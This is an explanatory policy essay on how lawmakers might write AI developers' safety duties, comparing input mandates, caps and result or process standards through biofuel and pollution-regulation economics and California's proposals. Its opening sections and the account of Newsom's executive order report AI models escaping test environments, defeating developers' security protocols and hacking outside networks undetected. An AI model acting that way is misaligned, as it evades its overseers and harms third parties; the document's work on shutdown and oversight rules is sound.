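# Volume mandates and direct standards for AI developers' safety obligations

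## What it means to mandate an input or to set a standard

A volume mandate is a legal duty to use, buy or spend at least a set amount of some input, regardless of the result. A direct standard specifies the result or conduct the lawmaker wants. Governments have used both for decades. The United States has a volume mandate for biofuel, which requires refiners to bring a set quantity to market every year. The European Union has a direct standard for new cars, which limits how many milligrams of nitrogen oxides they may emit per kilometre and lets manufacturers choose how to meet the limit.

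Lawmakers now face the same choice with the companies that develop AI. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) counts dozens of incidents in 2026 in which AI models escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. California's state government has since recommended binding safety standards for developers, and a state senator, Josh Becker, has announced a bill that would require developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety. Neither proposal is law as of early December 2026.

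### One aim, written as five duties

Suppose a legislature wants fewer dangerous failures of AI models, such as a model breaking out of the sealed computer system where its developer tests it and attacking somebody else's network. A drafter could turn that aim into any of the duties below. The figures in them are invented.

| Duty on the developer | Type | Link in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at least 10% of the yearly research budget on safety | Share mandate | Input |
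| Use no more than 20% of computing for AI systems that do AI research | Input cap | Input |
| Test each new model for at least 60 days before release | Volume mandate | Input to one activity |
| Release no model that leaves its test environment in more than 1 in 10,000 trial runs | Performance standard | Result |
| Write, publish and follow a plan for finding and containing dangerous behaviour | Process standard | Activity |

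The right-hand column runs from a company's inputs to public harm. Inputs are money, staff time and computing. Staff use them for activity, such as experiments, tests and reviews. This activity produces a result, meaning a measurable property of the finished model. Harm is the damage the model does to people and property when it acts in the world. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly divides AI research into inputs, process and outputs to track how far AI speeds up its own development. A safety law needs harm as a further stage because a model can pass its tests and still do damage under conditions the tests didn't cover.

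The minimum share of research spending is a share mandate, a volume mandate expressed as a fraction. If a company doubles or halves its research, the required safety work doubles or halves too, whereas a fixed sum stays the same unless the legislature changes it. Both kinds of mandate regulate only the input. Between January and September 2026, the workweeks that OpenAI documented on safety and alignment (the effort to make models do what people intend) rose by 77%, partly through new hires and partly because existing researchers moved over. That figure can't be used to estimate how often an OpenAI model will attack an outside network, and a regulator enforcing a share mandate would also lack such an estimate, even if every company complied in full.

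A volume mandate sets a minimum for an input believed to produce safety, while an input cap sets a maximum for one believed to produce danger. Both invite relabelling, in which a company reclassifies its existing work instead of changing it. The company can meet a minimum by calling ordinary work safety research, or stay under a cap by calling the capped work something else. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports a Californian cap, accepts this in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, where he lists a definition of AI research that companies cannot escape by renaming the work among the first things drafters have to get right.

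The test-days duty in the table is a volume mandate, even though testing is an activity. The input is time, which the law requires the company to use for testing. The duty counts only days, so 60 days of weak tests satisfy it as fully as 60 days of good ones.

A performance standard sets a required level for a measured result and lets the company choose how to reach it. A developer could meet the escape limit in the table with better training, tighter containment, a less capable model or anything else that works. Proving compliance can take a lot of testing. A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trial runs can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Verifying a limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without an escape, and the result holds only for conditions like those of the trials.

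Performance standards that apply to an average are called intensity standards. California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard limits the average greenhouse-gas emissions per unit of energy across the fuels a supplier sells, so a clean fuel can offset a dirty one. An AI equivalent might limit serious failures per million tasks across all of a company's models. Averaging makes sense for carbon dioxide because every tonne does the same damage, but it suits rare disasters poorly because a company's safe models don't make up for one that causes a catastrophe.

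A process standard, also known as management-based regulation, requires a company to plan, assess, document, and then do what it planned. California already has one in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). The act requires a large developer to write a safety framework for its models, publish it on its website and carry it out, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The developer chooses most of what goes into the framework. A company that sometimes misses an ambitious plan is therefore out of compliance, though it could have complied by writing a timid plan and following it.

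None of the duties in the table depends on harm having occurred. Laws triggered by harm mostly work afterwards, by making the responsible party pay, and in the worst cases that comes late. According to the news outlet CalMatters, California law counts a risk as catastrophic when a single event could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in theft or property damage. A regulator who waited for such events would have nothing to enforce until one had happened.

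Bills often mix the types, and some leave the choice open. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, which would empower CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to hold developers to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". A bound on capabilities limits a result, and a bound on inputs is an input cap, so Congress would leave the choice between them to CAISI. The draft also covers the harm end of the chain, through a liability regime for unintended actions that models take against third parties.

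### The biofuel obligation

The usual example of a volume mandate is the United States' Renewable Fuel Standard, which Congress created in 2005 and enlarged in 2007. The 2007 statute sets a national volume for each year, rising from 9 billion gallons of renewable fuel in 2008 to 36 billion in 2022, and leaves later volumes to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency divides the year's volume by the petrol and diesel it expects the country to use, and every refiner and importer must hand in credits for the resulting percentage of its own fuel sales. If the national volume were 20 billion gallons and expected fuel use 200 billion, a refiner selling 1 billion gallons would need credits for 100 million. Each batch of biofuel generates credits, which a refiner can earn by blending or buy from others. Congress wanted to reduce dependence on imported oil and greenhouse-gas emissions, but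 a refiner with enough credits has complied regardless of the effect on either. Even this standard is not quite a pure volume mandate, because most fuels must beat petrol or diesel on emissions by a set margin before they count, and the agency has repeatedly cut the volumes Congress set.

### Compute, evaluations and frontier developers

Several of the AI proposals use compute the way the fuel law uses gallons. Compute is the computing work used in training, testing or running AI models. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's internal parameters, and its size is commonly given as a number of arithmetic operations. American law repeatedly uses the figure of 10²⁶ operations. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips would need about four months.

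A drafter can also count compute in chip-hours or in money. A cap of one million chip-hours permits more work each time a faster chip comes out, and a cap in dollars permits more as computing gets cheaper, while a cap in operations always permits the same amount. Shares are less affected, because better hardware raises both the numerator and the denominator.

Besides training, developers spend compute on experiments that never become products, on safety tests, and on running finished models for customers and their own staff. Some of the work those models do for staff is now research on the next model. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software on their own. When AI systems themselves do the work of building better AI, it is called automated AI research. Its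 extreme form, in which a model designs its own successor without human input, is called recursive self-improvement.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, before or after release. To test capability, evaluators might check whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. To test tendency, they might give it a task with a forbidden shortcut and count how often it takes the shortcut. The measured rate depends on which tasks are used. When OpenAI measured how often its agents completed research work unaided, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A legal limit on a success or failure rate would mean little unless the set of tasks were also fixed, and a company that chose the tasks could largely determine its own score.

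All these kinds of duty usually fall only on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large, and must publish the safety framework, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold and presumes that general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also used a spending test, covering models above 10²⁶ operations whose training had cost more than $100 million.

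These thresholds measure an input without capping it. A company may exceed 10²⁶ operations, but it then becomes subject to the law. In California, that mostly means demanding paperwork. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's legislature, says the requirements are largely public reporting on capabilities, intended uses, risks and safety incidents. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California has no performance standard for these models. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a survey posted on an online forum, found no rule setting a substantive level of safety that a frontier model must reach before release.

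### Where California's proposals stand

Newsom set the current round in motion on 18 September 2026. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) he cited AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security protocols and hack other companies, in some instances undetected for months. He gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, in consultation with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services and with national experts. The agency had to address at least four ideas:

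- independent verifiers working on site in developers' laboratories;
- independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with verifiers checking continually that it works;
- a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report, to take in loss of control over a model.

An independent verifier is an outside body that checks a developer's safety claims or its compliance. Earlier that month, Newsom had signed SB 813, under which the state will certify such bodies but developers may choose whether to use them. The order set a deadline of 1 May 2027 for the criteria. The kill switch goes back to SB 1047, which would have required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down promptly. Newsom vetoed that bill, and Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state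 agencies*, therefore reported the order as a revival of parts of it.

All four ideas concern conduct or a working safeguard, and none sets a quantity. The order allowed the agency to go further, and it did. Its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites Anadolu Agency. The governor's office released it on 18 November. Four outside experts advised the agency: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford University. CalMatters credits the panel with drawing up the recommendations, but the governor's office names the agency as the author and the experts as people it consulted, which matches the order. The report is separate from *The California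 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an earlier expert group wrote and the legislature used in drafting SB 53.

Most of the November recommendations are direct standards. The state would set baseline requirements to replace those that companies now write for themselves, and these could require measured results or prescribe steps, depending on the drafting. Developers would undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment, and would have to report most critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. They would also have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, which is close to a performance standard because a demonstration can fail. One recommendation concerns an input instead. It would give the state the power to cap the share of compute that goes to automated AI research, though no cap would apply at the start.

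Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act, which is separate from the report, starts with an input mandate. It would require developers to devote a set share of their resources to safety research, with public reporting and independent verification. The San Francisco public radio station KALW describes the bill as forthcoming in the headline of *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, but as already introduced in the text. The headline is more likely to be correct, because legislators cannot introduce new bills until they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

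Nothing in the November report binds anyone until the legislature acts. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with legislators on incident reporting and shutdown authority. According to Wiblin, Becerra also endorsed standards and independent verification when he welcomed the report but did not mention the compute cap. An ordinary bill that passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency clause would make it effective on signature but needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold more than that in each, though some may not support the strongest provisions. The governor could instead call a special session, where a bill needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session closes.

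## Choosing between an input and a result

California's legislature will soon have both kinds of proposal in front of it. Becker's bill starts from an input, while most of the November recommendations start from conduct or a result. Both aim at fewer dangerous failures, so a drafter can't choose between them by looking at the aim. The choice depends mostly on four questions about the harm and the companies:

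- Can anyone measure the result before harm occurs?
- Does the regulator know how much safety a given amount of input produces?
- How much do firms differ, and how quickly do their methods change?
- Does the harm add up across firms, or does it depend on the worst one?

### When results are hard to measure

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government steps in. A technology-based rule requires a particular action, such as fitting a specific filter. A performance-based rule requires a particular output, and a management-based rule (a process standard) requires planning. A volume mandate is closest to a technology-based rule because it also specifies what a firm must do or use, but not the outcome it must achieve.

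The three differ in how well they work only because information and enforcement cost money. If both were free, a government could write an endlessly detailed technology rule and revise it whenever something better came along. Coglianese and Lazer reduce the choice to how much it costs the government to measure the result and how alike the firms are. Similarity matters because a regulator can find an action that suits every firm only if they have similar operations and their technology stays fairly stable.

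| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms differ, or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Result cheap to measure** | Technology or performance rule | Performance rule |
| **Result costly to measure** | Technology rule | Process standard |

Where a regulator can measure results, performance rules usually cost less than technology rules because each firm can look for its own cheapest method. The case for a process standard is strongest where the regulator can neither check the outcome nor specify the right action, but the firms know a good deal about their own risks.

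"Measure" here includes calculating a result from an input. A regulator can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from the amount and type of fuel burned, without a detector on every chimney. When the conversion from input to result is that reliable, a rule on the input works about as well as a rule on the result. Regulators have no such way to calculate how much safety a given amount of safety research will produce.

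American meat inspection shows how an industry can end up in the bottom right-hand cell. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell ("poke and sniff"), which is poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at each stage of production, set a limit at every point where they could control one, monitor those points and keep records. The firms choose the limits and the methods. Inspectors check the plans and records and can take their own samples.

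Chemical accidents are a closer comparison for AI because the worst ones are rare. A plant that has never exploded may be safe or just lucky, and regulators can't tell which from its record. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people, American regulators looked for new approaches. The workplace safety agency's 1992 rule requires firms to analyse what could go wrong in each process that uses dangerous chemicals, write operating procedures for normal running and emergencies, certify those procedures every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years.

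Although the few frontier AI companies resemble one another, their methods change within months, and the harms that worry legislators most are too rare to measure. SB 53's safety frameworks therefore mostly suit the industry. Their main weakness is that a firm can satisfy the law with a timid plan. Coglianese and Lazer's case for requiring plans depends on the regulator getting firms to take public goals seriously when they plan and then to carry out the plans. SB 53 is stricter about carrying out plans than Massachusetts, which requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to follow the plans.

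Coglianese and Nash are more cautious in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. They conclude that management-based strategies can produce positive results, but probably not large or reliable enough ones to be the mainstay of environmental protection. A drafter who can measure even part of the result therefore has good reason to write a performance standard for that part. For example, a regulator can test whether a company can shut down its model within an hour, even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe can't be tested.

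### Five ways to write one limit

Firms also respond differently to rules that have the same goal. Helfand (1988), in *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control*, compared five ways of writing a pollution limit. Her model firm makes one product from two inputs. Both inputs help production, but one adds to pollution and the other reduces it. She set each rule to cut pollution to the same level, then compared what the firm would do. The table lists the rules from lowest to highest output, with a rough AI counterpart for each.

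| Rule | Rough AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Cap on output | Limit on the number of models a company may release |
| Cap on the polluting input | Cap on compute for automated AI research |
| Limit on total pollution | Limit on the total number of serious failures |
| Limit on pollution per unit of output or input | Limit on serious failures per million tasks |
| Minimum use of the pollution-reducing input | Minimum amount of safety research |

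The firm's profits are highest under the limit on total pollution, because that rule lets it choose the cheapest way to pollute less. Each of the other rules leads it to a mix of inputs that costs more for the same pollution.

In Helfand's analysis, requiring a minimum amount of the pollution-reducing input raises output above what the firm would have produced with no rule, because the firm must buy more of something that also helps production. The requirement can even increase use of the polluting input if the two inputs complement each other, meaning that more of one makes the other more productive.

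The same could happen with AI. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model easier to sell. If a company had to do more of it, its other research might become more profitable, and the company might expand that too. This would depend on the kind of safety research the company chose, and a rule that sets only the amount leaves that choice to the company.

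Helfand also cites estimates for the steel industry by the economist Thomas, who found that requiring firms to spend money on pollution control, a volume mandate, had a welfare cost 30 to 40% higher than a plain emissions limit. The costs were small, at around 1 to 1.4% of the value of steel output. Restricting the polluting fuel directly, an input cap, cost about 30% of the value of output. These estimates can't be applied to AI, because nobody knows how easily an AI company could replace a restricted input.

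### Two fuels, then three

Helfand's minimum is a fixed quantity, not a share. In the simplest case, a minimum share is identical to an intensity standard.

Suppose a supplier can sell petrol, with an emissions intensity of 100 per unit of energy, and a biofuel with an intensity of 70. If biofuel makes up a share *s* of its sales, the average intensity is 100 × (1 − *s*) + 70 × *s*, or 100 − 30*s*. A minimum share of 10% is therefore equivalent to a maximum average intensity of 97, and the supplier has the same choices under either rule. More generally, for petrol of intensity *H*, biofuel of intensity *L* and a limit of *M*, the equivalent minimum share is (*H* − *M*)/(*H* − *L*), so legislators only have to decide how strict the rule should be.

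The supplier can now also use a better biofuel with an intensity of 20. The figures below are invented, and the costs are what the supplier pays above the price of petrol.

| | Biofuel at 70 | Biofuel at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per unit | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Reduction in intensity compared with petrol | 30 points | 80 points |
| Extra cost per point | 0.0100 | 0.0075 |

Under a 10% share mandate, every unit of biofuel counts the same, so the supplier buys the 70 fuel, which costs less per unit. Replacing 10% of its petrol with this fuel reduces the average by 3 points, to 97, and adds 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 to the cost of each unit of fuel sold.

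An intensity standard of 97 requires the same 3-point cut, but the supplier now buys the fuel with the lowest cost per point, which is the 20 fuel. That fuel needs to make up only 3/80 of its sales, or 3.75%. The added cost is 0.0375 × 0.60 = 0.0225, a quarter less for the same reduction. Spending the full 0.030 on the 20 fuel would lower the average by 4 points.

Suppliers choose different fuels under the two rules only because the fuel that costs less per unit costs more per point. If the 20 fuel cost less than 0.30 extra, suppliers would buy it under either rule. If it cost more than 0.80 extra, they would buy the 70 fuel under either rule. A share mandate therefore does little damage when the qualifying inputs are about equally effective, or when the most effective one is also the cheapest. It wastes money when the inputs vary a lot in effectiveness and the law gives them equal credit.

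*Tradable Performance Standards in the Transportation Sector* (Yeh, Burtraw and colleagues, 2020) describes both designs in American fuel policy. Under the national Renewable Fuel Standard, suppliers earn credits by volume of biofuel, adjusted for energy content. Under California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard, they earn credits for each tonne of carbon dioxide their fuel saves relative to the standard, so a cleaner fuel earns more. Giving better inputs extra weight would move a share mandate toward an intensity standard like California's, and perfect weights would make it one, but the drafter would need to know how much better each input is.

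A government could reasonably accept the waste. Yeh and colleagues note that governments usually write volume requirements to push a chosen technology into the market, hoping that wider use will make it cheaper. Under an intensity standard, suppliers have little reason to buy a fuel that is expensive today but might be cheap in ten years. Safety research has a similar problem, because work on a new way of inspecting a model's internal reasoning may take years to affect any test score. A legislature could want a minimum amount of such work before it produces measurable results. It would have to name the kind of work, since a company with a general quota has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest work that qualifies.

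### Ratios don't limit totals

An intensity standard can be cheaper than a share mandate and still fail to reduce the harm. Suppose suppliers sell 100 units of petrol at intensity 100 and 10 units of biofuel at 70. Total emissions are 10,700 and the average intensity is about 97.3. The government sets a limit of 95 on the average. Suppliers could comply by halving petrol sales to 50 units, which would cut emissions to 5,700. They could also comply by keeping petrol sales at 100 units and doubling biofuel sales to 20, which would raise emissions to 11,400. The average would be 95 in both cases. A share mandate wouldn't help, because biofuel would also be one-sixth of sales in both.

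Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) worked out when an intensity standard would raise emissions. A binding standard acts as a tax on fuels dirtier than the limit and a subsidy on fuels cleaner than it, so firms sell less of the dirty fuel and more of the clean one. The clean fuel still emits something, so if its supply and demand respond much more strongly than those for the dirty fuel, the extra emissions can exceed the savings. A lax limit makes this more likely. The tax or subsidy on a fuel is proportional to its distance from the limit, so a limit close to the dirty fuel's intensity means a small tax and a large subsidy. Emissions can rise only if total energy use rises as well.

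Holland and colleagues thought this outcome unlikely for the American fuel market. When they simulated a national standard, emissions fell under a range of assumptions about how supply and demand respond to prices. Under one set of assumptions, a 10% cut in intensity reduced emissions by 45%. The stronger objection was cost, since a 10% cut in intensity cost $307 to $2,272 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, while an efficient policy achieved the same reductions for $60 to $868.

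One efficient policy changes only the denominator of the emissions ratio. Regulators divide this year's emissions by the energy sold in a past year instead of this year. A supplier can then no longer improve its score by selling more clean fuel, and the ratio becomes a limit on total emissions. But the choice of base year determines how much each company may emit for as long as the policy lasts, so companies have a lot to gain by arguing about it.

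Outside fuel policy too, people can meet a standard set as a ratio by changing the denominator. *Standards versus Standards* (Helfand, 1991) warns that a limit on pollution per unit of output could increase pollution. It also reports that officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency worried that a limit on water pollution per unit of water would only lead factories to use more water. Holland and colleagues note that a required pass rate gives a school a reason to keep weak pupils out of the exam. They cite research that found Florida schools reclassified more low performers as disabled, and so exempt, after the state introduced a new test. In South Africa, pass rates for the school-leaving exam rose after 1997 while the number of pupils who passed fell slightly.

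A limit on serious AI failures per million tasks would have the same weakness. A company could lower its failure rate by adding millions of easy tasks, and its total failures could still rise as it grew. If the failure rate halved while use tripled, there would be 50% more failures. A limit on the rate also limits the total when demand is fixed, but use of AI models is growing fast. A drafter who cares about the total should limit it directly, or set in advance the number of tasks used to calculate the rate.

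Charging companies for each unit of harm would also avoid the problem, because they would pay for every failure however many tasks they ran. Liability is similar, except that companies pay after the damage occurs. Coglianese and Lazer note that liability alone is sometimes too weak to make firms take enough care.

### Two developers

In the fuel example, the rule about the result was cheaper than the rule about the input. A rule about the input can be cheaper when companies differ in how well they turn the input into safety.

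Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of a serious incident in a year without testing. Doing *x* units of testing reduces the chance to 10 × e^(−*kx*) per cent, where *k* measures how effective each unit is. Developer A tests well, with a *k* of 0.16, and Developer B tests badly, with a *k* of 0.05. Each unit of testing costs 1. The table compares three rules, again with invented figures.

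| Rule | Units of testing (A, B) | A's risk | B's risk | Sum of risks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten units of testing each | 10, 10 | 2.0% | 6.1% | 8.1% | 20 |
| No developer above 4% | 5.7, 18.3 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 24 |
| Average of 4%, with trading | 10.4, 9.9 | 1.9% | 6.1% | 8.0% | 20.3 |

The performance standard costs about 20% more than the volume mandate and leaves almost the same total risk. It lets developer A, which reduces risk cheaply, cut its testing nearly in half, and makes developer B do a lot of testing that achieves little. But it also ensures that no developer has a risk above 4%.

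Trading keeps the standard but lets A go below 4% and sell the difference to B. The cost falls back to about 20, and B returns to 6.1%. This is why economists usually like trading when firms differ. For American car fuel economy, Yeh and colleagues cite an estimate that full trading could cut the cost of a 40% improvement by more than 10%. But trading works as intended only if a reduction at one company is worth as much as a reduction at another.

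Whether the 4% standard is worth its extra cost depends on how the harm comes about. If the incidents are independent accidents, the chance of at least one is 8.0% under the volume mandate and 7.8% under the 4% standard. That is a poor return on the extra cost, even if each accident would be a catastrophe. But someone who wants to misuse a model for a cyberattack can try every company's model and needs only one of them to fail, so B's weak protection matters far more than A's strong protection, and the 4% limit for everyone is worth the extra cost. The case for limiting the worst company therefore depends on more than how severe the harm would be. The limit is justified when somebody can seek out that company's model, or when one company's failure is enough to cause the damage and the others' precautions can't prevent it.

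The volume mandate looks good here partly because of the figures. At ten units each, one more unit of testing would reduce either developer's risk by about 0.30 percentage points, so an equal split happens to achieve the total risk with close to the least testing possible. At 30 units each, the total risk would be 2.3%, but a standard of about 1.16% for each company would achieve the same total with about 57 units of testing instead of 60. The volume mandate would require more because A would do a lot of testing that barely reduced its risk. A regulator who didn't know each company's *k* couldn't tell which situation it was in.

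A regulator can count units of testing from records, but to enforce the 4% standard it would need to know each company's yearly chance of disaster, which it can't observe. It would have to set the standard on something measurable that it believed to be related, such as the failure rate in a fixed set of tests.

### A standard on the wrong company

In the examples so far, each company is responsible for its own product. But many AI products pass through two companies, one that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a purpose such as medical advice. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for the adapted product but requires only the company that adapts it to meet that level.

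The two companies are called the generalist and the specialist. The generalist moves first and brings the model up to some level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. Each pays for its own contribution, and the cost rises with the square of the amount, so doubling a contribution quadruples its cost. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue in proportions they agree on beforehand.

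In the worked example, where all the cost and revenue parameters are 1, the unregulated product reaches a safety level of 0.50, with each company contributing 0.25. Setting a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist lowers safety to 0.49 in the model, even though the unregulated product already exceeds that minimum.

The reason is easiest to see if the companies always split revenue equally. Without regulation, a generalist that contributed nothing would earn less profit, because the specialist would find it worth raising safety only to 0.25. With the minimum in place, the specialist must raise safety to 0.49 whatever the generalist contributes, so the generalist can contribute nothing and save its entire cost while losing very little revenue. Its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, so in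 the worst case safety drops by a quarter. In Laufer and colleagues' own calculation, the companies can also renegotiate the split. Both still contribute, but the generalist's share of the revenue rises to about 88%, and safety again ends at 0.49.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, for every split in which both companies get something, some weak minimum backfires, but a minimum at or above the unregulated level can't. Placing duties on both companies can make everyone better off. With a minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the final product, safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do so until the law required it.

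A duty on the specialist's input wouldn't backfire in this model. If the law required the specialist to add at least 0.30 regardless of the starting point, with the same equal split, the specialist would add 0.30 whatever the generalist did. The generalist could then no longer leave the specialist to fill the gap, so it would still contribute 0.25 and the product would reach 0.55. This is an advantage of input duties where several companies share the work, although a regulator would need a way to measure what the specialist had added.

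These results are theoretical and depend on strong assumptions. The first is that safety is a single number that a regulator can observe and enforce. The second is that customers pay for safety, so companies invest in it even without a law. The third is that the specialist can add safety but can't remove it, and has no rival generalist to switch to. If customers couldn't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, an unregulated generalist would have little reason to invest in safety, so a weak standard couldn't reduce that investment by much.

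The Californian proposals mostly avoid this problem because they put duties on frontier developers, who are the generalists. In one of Laufer and colleagues' simulations, with one generalist and three specialists, regulating only the generalist raised safety slightly in all three products. The problem could arise if a compromise exempted the developers and set a mild standard for the businesses that build on their models.

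## Setting the number and revising it

A legislature that chooses a volume mandate has to name an amount, often years before anyone knows whether that much of the input will exist. The Renewable Fuel Standard shows how far off the amount can be. In 2007 Congress set a schedule for cellulosic biofuel, which producers make from the fibrous parts of plants, that rose from 100 million gallons in 2010 to 16 billion in 2022. For 2022, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required about 0.63 billion gallons, or 4% of the scheduled amount.

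### How a national volume reaches a refiner

EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), the final rule for 2026 and 2027, sets out the mandate's four overlapping parts in detail. Cellulosic fuel must have lifecycle greenhouse-gas emissions at least 60% below those of the fuel it replaces. Biomass-based diesel, which comes mostly from vegetable oil, used cooking oil and animal fat, must be at least 50% below. Both count towards a larger requirement for "advanced" fuel, and all advanced fuel counts towards the total. The rest of the total can be any qualifying fuel and is mostly corn ethanol.

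According to EPA, each credit refiners hand in represents one gallon of ethanol or the equivalent amount of another fuel. A gallon of biomass-based diesel earns about 1.6 credits because it contains more energy than a gallon of ethanol. The table combines the volumes in EPA's *Detailed Fact Sheet* (2026) with the percentages in Rigzone's *EPA Adopts New RFS, Leaves Out Renewable Power*.

| Requirement | 2026, billion credits | 2026, share | 2027, billion credits | 2027, share |
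|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellulosic fuel | 1.36 | 0.79% | 1.43 | 0.84% |
| Biomass-based diesel | 9.07 | 5.24% | 9.20 | 5.37% |
| All advanced fuel | 11.10 | 6.42% | 11.32 | 6.61% |
| All renewable fuel | 26.81 | 15.50% | 27.02 | 15.78% |

EPA calculates each percentage from expected sales of non-renewable fuel, minus the fuel it expects to exempt. At 15.5%, a refiner that sells 1 billion gallons in 2026 needs 155 million credits. At least 64.2 million must come from advanced fuel, including 52.4 million from biomass-based diesel and 7.9 million from cellulosic fuel. Corn ethanol can supply the other 90.8 million.

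Refiners can use a credit in the year a producer generates it or the year after, and can meet up to 20% of an obligation with the previous year's credits. They can also carry a shortfall into the next year. EPA wants the industry to hold a reserve of credits because a bad harvest could otherwise leave some refiners unable to comply. Refiners and traders recently held about 3.6 billion spare credits outside the cellulosic category, or 13% of the total requirement for 2026.

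EPA fixes the percentage in advance, so the required quantity of biofuel rises and falls with fuel sales. The 2026 figures imply that EPA expects sales of about 173 billion gallons. If refiners sold 5% more, they would need 28.2 billion credits instead of 26.8 billion.

The statutory schedule had no such adjustment. *How Biofuel Mandates Raise Food and Energy Prices* (2022), a critique of the programme by the think tank IFP, calculates that the original volumes would have reached 26.7% of American fuel use, compared with an actual 13.7%. One reason for the gap is that Americans used much less fuel than Congress had expected. IFP proposes replacing the volumes with blending percentages, which would have corrected that error. But a percentage wouldn't have helped with cellulosic fuel, because hardly anyone was making it.

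### When the input doesn't exist

The law requires EPA to reduce the cellulosic volume whenever expected production falls short of it, and EPA did so every year from 2010 to 2022. Since then, EPA has set the volumes itself, and Congress requires it to choose cellulosic figures that it doesn't expect to waive. It still had to cut the 2024 figure, and it then had to cut the 2025 figure from 1.38 billion credits to 1.21 billion.

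Most cellulosic fuel is gas from landfills and farm waste, which suppliers compress or liquefy for natural gas vehicles. A little is ethanol made from the fibre in corn kernels. EPA expects no other cellulosic fuel in 2026 or 2027, because no American producer of fuels from wood or household waste has yet sustained production.

The cause of the shortage has also changed. EPA based its 2023–2025 volumes on growth in production, but it now expects producers to make more gas than natural-gas vehicles can burn. The number of credits that holders had to retire because the gas was not used for transport rose from 0.4 million in 2024 to 74.5 million in 2025. EPA therefore set the new volumes by estimating how much gas the vehicles will use. A regulator that looked only at the number of producers would have missed this limit on demand.

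EPA couldn't choose a high figure just to encourage investment, because a federal appeals court held in 2013 that its cellulosic projections must take a "neutral aim at accuracy". Biogas companies now complain that the figures are too low, according to Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Record-High 2026–2027 Renewable Fuel Standard Volume Obligations*. An accurate forecast can still support production, because it assumes that the credits will keep paying for some of it. But a two-year forecast gives a producer deciding whether to build a plant less assurance than a schedule that rises for fifteen years, provided that the producer believes the schedule. A legislature that wants its number to increase supply has to give the regulator that purpose explicitly.

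### The limit on ethanol and the 2013 price jump

Corn ethanol is plentiful, but ordinary American petrol is only 10% ethanol. Few filling stations sell higher blends, which need suitable vehicles, pumps and tanks. Americans bought about 135 billion gallons of petrol in 2021, which at 10% would hold 13.5 billion gallons of ethanol. The industry calls this limit the blend wall. It is lower than the 15 billion gallons of conventional biofuel the mandate leaves room for, and American plants can make more than 18 billion gallons of ethanol a year.

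Until 2013, credits mostly cost less than 6 cents a gallon. They then rose above $1 because the mandate required more ethanol than petrol could easily absorb. Beyond that point, refiners have to sell high-ethanol blends or buy more expensive biodiesel, and the credit price has to cover the extra cost. Because refiners can bank credits for later use, they will pay more for one today if they expect a shortage next year.

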